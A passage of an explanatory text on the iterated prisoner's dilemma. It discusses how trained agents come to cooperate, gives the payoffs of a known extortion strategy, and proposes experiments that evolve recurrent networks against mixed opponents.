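3. **Cooperation.** When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, each pushed the other toward more cooperation, both within matches and through changes to the weights.

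A known extortion strategy shows how the second step can work. With the usual payoffs, the strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only its opponent defected, 7/26 after only it defected, and 0 after mutual defection. In a long match, an opponent that always defects averages about 1 point a round. One that always cooperates averages 1.91, while the extorting player averages 3.73. An opponent that adapts to increase its own payoff will therefore cooperate, even though the extorting player earns more.

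If two such extorting players meet, they eventually defect in every round and get 1 point each. Either could raise its score to 1.91 by switching to steady cooperation, so both have a reason to become more cooperative. However, the trained agents were more complex than this example.

The version without random opponents also left out the initial training on games between random fixed strategies, which one of the two methods used to prepare its networks. For that method, the comparison does not separate the effect of meeting varied opponents during training from the effect of this preparation.

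The experiment shows that agents can learn to cooperate when they train against both adaptive and varied fixed opponents. Weis and colleagues trained each agent with gradient-based learning, so the experiment does not establish that an evolving population would also cooperate. In a single evolving population, extorting players would meet more copies of themselves as they spread, and their scores would fall toward 1 point a round.

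The second step may also require opponents that adapt. Harper and colleagues found that evolving for payoff against their library did not produce extortion strategies of this kind, and they suggest that harsh retaliation by several library strategies may be why. Most of the library's strategies also follow fixed rules, so a player cannot change how they will play in later matches.

The players also need enough memory to identify an opponent during the match. Jaśkowski and colleagues used the same half-and-half mixture of opponents in their prisoner's dilemma, but their players were one-round look-up tables selected by wins. A direct test would be to evolve recurrent networks for payoff against that mixture and evolve others against only one of the two kinds of opponent. All of the networks would then play library strategies that none of them had met.
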